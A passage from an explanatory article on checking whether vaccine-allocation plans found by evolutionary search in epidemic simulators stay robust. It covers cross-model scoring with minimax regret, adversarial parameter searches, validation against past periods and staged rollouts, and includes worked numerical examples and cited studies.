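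| Search again as data arrive | Errors that show up under the current plan | What a different plan would have achieved |

### Scoring the finalists in other models

In a cross-model test, the planner runs the best candidates from the search, unchanged, in models with different assumptions. The test should include some runners-up, because a planner who tests only the winner may learn that it does badly in other models without learning what to use instead.

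In an invented example, a search in model 1 has produced three finalists. The table gives their losses in three models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 24 | 15 | 15.0 | 24 | 14 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 12 | 10.3 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10.7 | 12 | 6 |

A's regret in model 2 is 14, because it loses 24 there and B loses only 10. B's regrets in the three models are 3, 0 and 3, and C's are 6, 1 and 0. The minimax regret rule chooses the allocation x with the smallest value of

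max_m [J_m(x) − min_y J_m(y)]

where m runs over the models and y over the allocations. It picks B.

If the main model, model 1, is accurate, the more robust allocation, B, loses 9, compared with 6 for A. If either of the other models is accurate, B's regret is at most 3, whereas A's could reach 14. The larger vaccination programme in the Seattle study involved a similar trade-off.

Da Cruz, Cardoso and Takahashi (2017), in *Multiobjective synthesis of robust vaccination policies*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search an SIR model for vaccination policies with low cost and few infections. The policies varied in the number of campaigns, the percentage of people vaccinated and the time between campaigns. The search produced a set of policies with different trade-offs between the two objectives. The researchers then simulated these policies in an individual-based (agent-based) model and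 discarded those that were not robust.

The SIR equations give the same epidemic every time, so a policy that only just contains it could fail in the individual-based model, where the epidemic varies by chance. Filtering cannot recover a policy that did poorly in the equations but would have done well in the individual-based model, because the search has already rejected it. The individual-based model was also only a stand-in for a real population.

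### Average, worst case or regret

An average requires a weight for each model. If the planner gives model 1 some weight and divides the rest equally between the other two, A has the lowest average loss when that weight is above about 74 per cent, C when it is below 25 per cent, and B in between. A planner who is 80 per cent sure of model 1 and cares only about the average should therefore still choose A.

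B and C have the same worst case, 12. Now suppose that model 3 predicted 30 more losses under every allocation. C's worst case would be 39 and B's 42, so C would win, although the extra 30 does not change the ranking in any model. The regrets would not change either, so minimax regret would still pick B. Song traces the excessive caution of worst-case methods to a related problem, which is that they judge each option under its own worst conditions instead of comparing all the options under the same conditions.

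Worst-case scoring can still work well. Fan, Hong and Zhang (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best*, applied it to scheduling appointments for an operation at a large Chinese hospital. No surgeon there had performed the operation more than 138 times in 2014, too few for statistical tests to rule out either of two quite different distributions of its duration. Schedules chosen by their worst case had significantly lower operating costs than those from other common methods. Fan and colleagues nevertheless consider averaging equally important and advise decision-makers to look at both.

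An odd weakness of minimax regret is that adding an allocation the planner will not use can change the choice among the others. Suppose we add a fourth allocation, D, which has a loss of 20 in models 1 and 2 but only 2 in model 3. Its largest regret is 14, too high for it to be chosen. However, D lowers the best loss in model 3 from 9 to 2. This raises B's largest regret to 10 and C's to 7, so the choice changes from B to C.

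Losses from different models may not be comparable, for instance if one model counts infections and another counts reported cases. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* avoids this problem by treating each model's ranking of the interventions as a ballot and counting the ballots with electoral rules. In two outbreak examples, every rule chose the same interventions as the average projections did. However, rankings don't show how much worse one intervention is than another. In the invented example, A ranks last in both model 2 and model 3, although its regret is 14 in one and 6 in the other.

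If the planner gives the three models equal weight, the allocations are equally likely to be the best, since each performs best in one model. *Selection of the Most Probable Best* (Kim, Kim and Song, 2022) suggests that collecting more data may reduce the risk of a wrong choice when several options are about equally likely to be the best.

*Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* shows how the best strategy can depend on the criterion. It compares four ways of leaving lockdown in an individual-based model with uncertain parameters. Contact tracing was the most likely to keep the number of intensive-care patients within the capacity of 109 beds per million people, but it was also more likely than two of the other strategies to produce a peak above 400. Officials who wanted the best chance of staying within capacity would therefore choose tracing, though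 those more worried about a very high peak might prefer another strategy. The result depended more on how long tracing took than on the probability of tracing an exposed person, so a department that chose tracing would have good reason to check its speed first.

### Building robustness into the search

Testing the finalists cannot find a robust allocation if the search has already discarded them all. A robust evolutionary search therefore scores each candidate under many sets of parameters, and in several models if they are available. It then selects parents by their average score, worst score or largest regret.

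This can require many more simulator runs. With 24 runs for each of ten parameter sets in each of three models, a candidate needs 720 runs instead of 24. Estimating an average takes far fewer, because the program can draw a new model and parameter set for each of the original 24 runs. Estimating the worst case requires a reliable score for every combination, and noise makes the worst case look worse than it is. If a candidate's true loss is the same in three models, the highest of three independent estimates will be 0.85 standard errors too high on average, just as the best of three equal options looks 0.85 standard errors too good. Calculating regret requires first searching each model separately for its lowest loss. If one of those searches fails to find it, the program will underestimate every candidate's regret in that model.

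Once a search has used a model, that model is no longer an independent test of the allocation the search selects. An allocation selected for its scores in models 1, 2 and 3 may exploit faults in all three, so the planner should keep a fourth model out of the search for the final check.

In *Reopening California*, Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021) stress-tested 78 reopening strategies under a wide range of uncertain conditions. They found that plans that seemed sensible could lead to both unnecessary deaths and unnecessary days of restrictions. Plans with a fixed COVID-19 case threshold might also do worse than plans whose threshold changed over time, possibly because the same number of cases becomes less dangerous as more people become immune.

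The uncertain conditions should include late starts and poor compliance. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, a case study of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, recommends assessing uncertainty about the disease and the success of interventions in a single framework.

### Turning the search against the model

Randomly drawn parameters may miss the few combinations that overturn a result. John Miller's *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models* (1998) describes how to search automatically for combinations that "break" the model's implications.

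A planner could use a genetic algorithm for this. In the original search, the parameters stay fixed and the algorithm changes the allocation. In the test, the planner fixes a conclusion, for example that A beats B, and the algorithm changes the parameters within plausible limits, such as 10 per cent either way. Each candidate is now a list of parameter values, θ, and its score is

J(A, θ) − J(B, θ)

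The algorithm looks for high scores. If it finds a positive one, B is better than A under those parameters.

The search must be able to change several parameters at once, because their effects can reinforce each other. Suppose A leads B by 2 points. Raising any one of three parameters by 10 per cent reduces the lead to 1.6 points, and raising any two reduces it to 0.7. Raising all three puts B ahead by 0.7, whereas a modeller who had varied only one parameter at a time would expect A to stay ahead by 0.8. In a model with 30 parameters, there are more than 32,000 ways to raise or lower three of them by 10 per cent, so trying every combination in a slow simulator would take far too long.

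Miller demonstrated the method on World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. World3 links population, capital, agriculture, resources and pollution. In its standard run, resources become scarce and the population then falls sharply during the twenty-first century. Miller's search found "small, but powerful, nonlinear effects" that might point to vulnerabilities in the model.

Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, describe an earlier test done by hand. In 1976, Vermeulen and de Jongh averted the simulated collapse by changing three parameters by only 10 per cent each, starting in 1975. The parameters appear to have been the amount of industrial capital needed per unit of output, how long that capital lasts, and the share of industrial output that goes to consumption.

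Heath and colleagues then tested how World3 behaves under random errors by running it a million times, varying each parameter according to how much data supported it. The size of the population varied widely, with a normalised standard deviation of 0.43, but the general shape of the curves was stable. Only two of the 100 runs they plotted showed the population rising slowly throughout, with no sudden fall.

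The two findings are compatible. If the errors in three parameters are independent, as Heath and colleagues assumed, and each has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the chance that all three are at least 10 per cent off in the required directions is only 0.4 per cent. The chance could be much higher if one mistake affected all three. A hostile search can show that a reversal is possible, but the planner needs data to judge whether it is likely. The parameters that produce the reversal are good candidates for more careful measurement.

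The method has also been used outside policy models. A team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applied it to a cloud computing simulator to find conditions under which the system would fail (Mills, 2014, *Combining Genetic Algorithms & Simulation to Search for Failure Scenarios*).

This kind of search can change only the parameters that the model has. If the simulator omits care workers' contacts at work, adjusting their contact rate at home is unlikely to expose the omission. If the simulator is random, some of the thousands of parameter sets will seem to reverse the ranking by chance, so the planner should rerun any apparent reversal with new seeds.

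### Past periods in which the measures changed

Epidemic planners can use past data to learn where their simulator is unreliable, much as robot engineers can use a few real trials. They calibrate the simulator to the weeks before a change in measures, such as a school closure, enter the measures that people actually adopted, and compare the forecast with what happened next. They test across a change because a simulator could otherwise pass by continuing the current trend.

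Suppose two simulators both match an epidemic in which each case infects 1.3 others. One predicts that closing the schools will lower this number to 0.9, and the other predicts 1.1. If infections pass from person to person every five days, then after 20 days the first simulator predicts a 34 per cent fall in daily infections and the second a 46 per cent rise. Infection records from after the schools closed should show which prediction is closer, unless people also became more cautious for other reasons at the same time. Data from several places that closed their schools on different dates would reduce this problem.

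The test period should be about as long as the forecasts used in the search. Gonzalez-Parra and colleagues describe a German study in which the best groups to vaccinate first could change if the model forecast less than eight weeks ahead. A two-week forecast could therefore succeed without testing the part of the simulation that determines the ranking. The planner should also use each period only once, because a period becomes calibration data if the modellers keep adjusting the simulator until it matches that period.

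Clinical trials provide a check on the models' advice for one question about scarce vaccines, whether to delay the second dose. Most COVID-19 vaccines required two doses, and a health service could delay the second so that more people got a first. Gonzalez-Parra and colleagues found 15 modelling studies of this choice. Most favoured delay, which agreed with a pooled analysis of four randomised trials.

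Several of the studies identified the protection from one dose relative to two as a key parameter. With 1,000 doses, a health service can vaccinate 1,000 people once or 500 people twice. If one dose protects 60 per cent of people and two protect 90 per cent, the first option protects 600 people and the second 450. If effects on transmission are ignored, giving single doses protects more people whenever one dose gives more than half the protection of two. Trials can measure this ratio without putting whole cities on different schedules. They provide much less evidence about how the choice would change an epidemic, because they normally measure protection only in their participants.

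### Introducing the plan in stages

If a department cannot start everywhere at once, it can draw lots to decide which towns get the new plan first. The towns still using the old plan show roughly what it would have achieved in the others over the same weeks. The department could also randomly assign A to some towns and B to others to test directly whether the simulator ranks the two correctly.

Such a trial needs many towns to detect small differences reliably. Suppose attack rates vary between towns with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points at the 5 per cent significance level, the department needs about 16 towns per plan. For a difference of 2 points, it needs about 63 per plan. The best plans from a search often differ by less than 2 points.

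Infections also travel between towns, so the new plan may prevent some infections in towns that are still waiting for it. The measured difference will then understate the plan's benefit. Comparing towns that are far apart reduces this error, but such towns may differ more in other ways. A short trial can also miss benefits or harms that appear months later.

### Searching again as data arrive

After the first deliveries, the planner can recalibrate the simulator and search for the best use of the remaining doses. In the invented town with 300 doses, allocation A gives 200 to children and 100 to adults, while E gives 160 to children, 20 to adults and 120 to older people. Both give at least 160 doses to children and 20 to adults, so the planner can hand out those 180 before choosing between A and E, then use the new data to decide about the other 120. However, older people have to wait, and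 the delay could cause more deaths than the extra information prevents.

Even with frequent updates, a planner still needs to look far ahead. Gonzalez-Parra and colleagues cite a study in which a short horizon always favoured vaccinating older people first, even though this could lead to worse results in the long run. A planner who searches again every week but scores each option only over the next month could repeat that mistake each time.

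*Phase-wise evaluation and optimization of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* divides the US epidemic into phases and uses a genetic algorithm to search for better restrictions. For California's first phase, the algorithm found six combinations with lower estimated transmission and higher mobility than the best existing strategy. These are estimates, not measured results of applying the combinations, so they do not show whether updating the restrictions this way would have worked.

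### When every model shares an error

Critics of cross-model testing can object that several models may be wrong in the same way. If models 1, 2 and 3 all assume that vaccines work immediately, B may owe its robustness to that assumption. Adding models helps less than it seems to. Suppose that the models' errors in comparing two plans are equally large and have a correlation of ρ between every pair. The average of n models is then only as accurate as the average of

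n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 17 COVID-19 models that Shea and colleagues compared would be worth about 1.9 independent models.

The work on vote-processing rules supports this concern. Adding noisy models had little effect on the choice of intervention, but adding biased ones affected how robust the ranking was. Planners should therefore look for models that differ in their data and assumptions. Models built by different teams may still share these. In the Seattle study, for example, the researchers calibrated the compartmental model to FluTE's output, so any error in FluTE's epidemic curve without vaccination would also have affected the compartmental model.

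Including simple rules among the finalists, such as vaccinating schoolchildren first or dividing the doses in proportion to population, can limit the damage. Each rule takes no more computing time than one extra candidate. If a simple rule loses 6.5 points in the simulator and the evolved winner loses 6, choosing the rule gives up only half a point if the simulator is right. If the simulator is wrong, the rule is less likely to depend on the error, because people wrote it for reasons other than its score in the simulator, whereas the search kept the best-scoring of thousands of allocations.

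Evolved plans do not always have a large advantage over simple rules that they could lose in the real system. The rule that Shaw and colleagues derived from their evolved allocations did about as well as the allocations did. But the rule could share the errors that the allocations picked up from the simulator, so an existing official guideline is a more independent comparison. Simple rules also need testing, since some of the sensible-looking plans for California did badly.

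If the evolved plan scores far better than every simple rule, the planner needs to know why. One way to find out is to change suspect assumptions one at a time and score the plan and the rules again. If the plan loses its lead when the simulated vaccine takes two weeks to work, the lead came from the vaccine working too quickly in the simulator, even if every model in the comparison had the same flaw.
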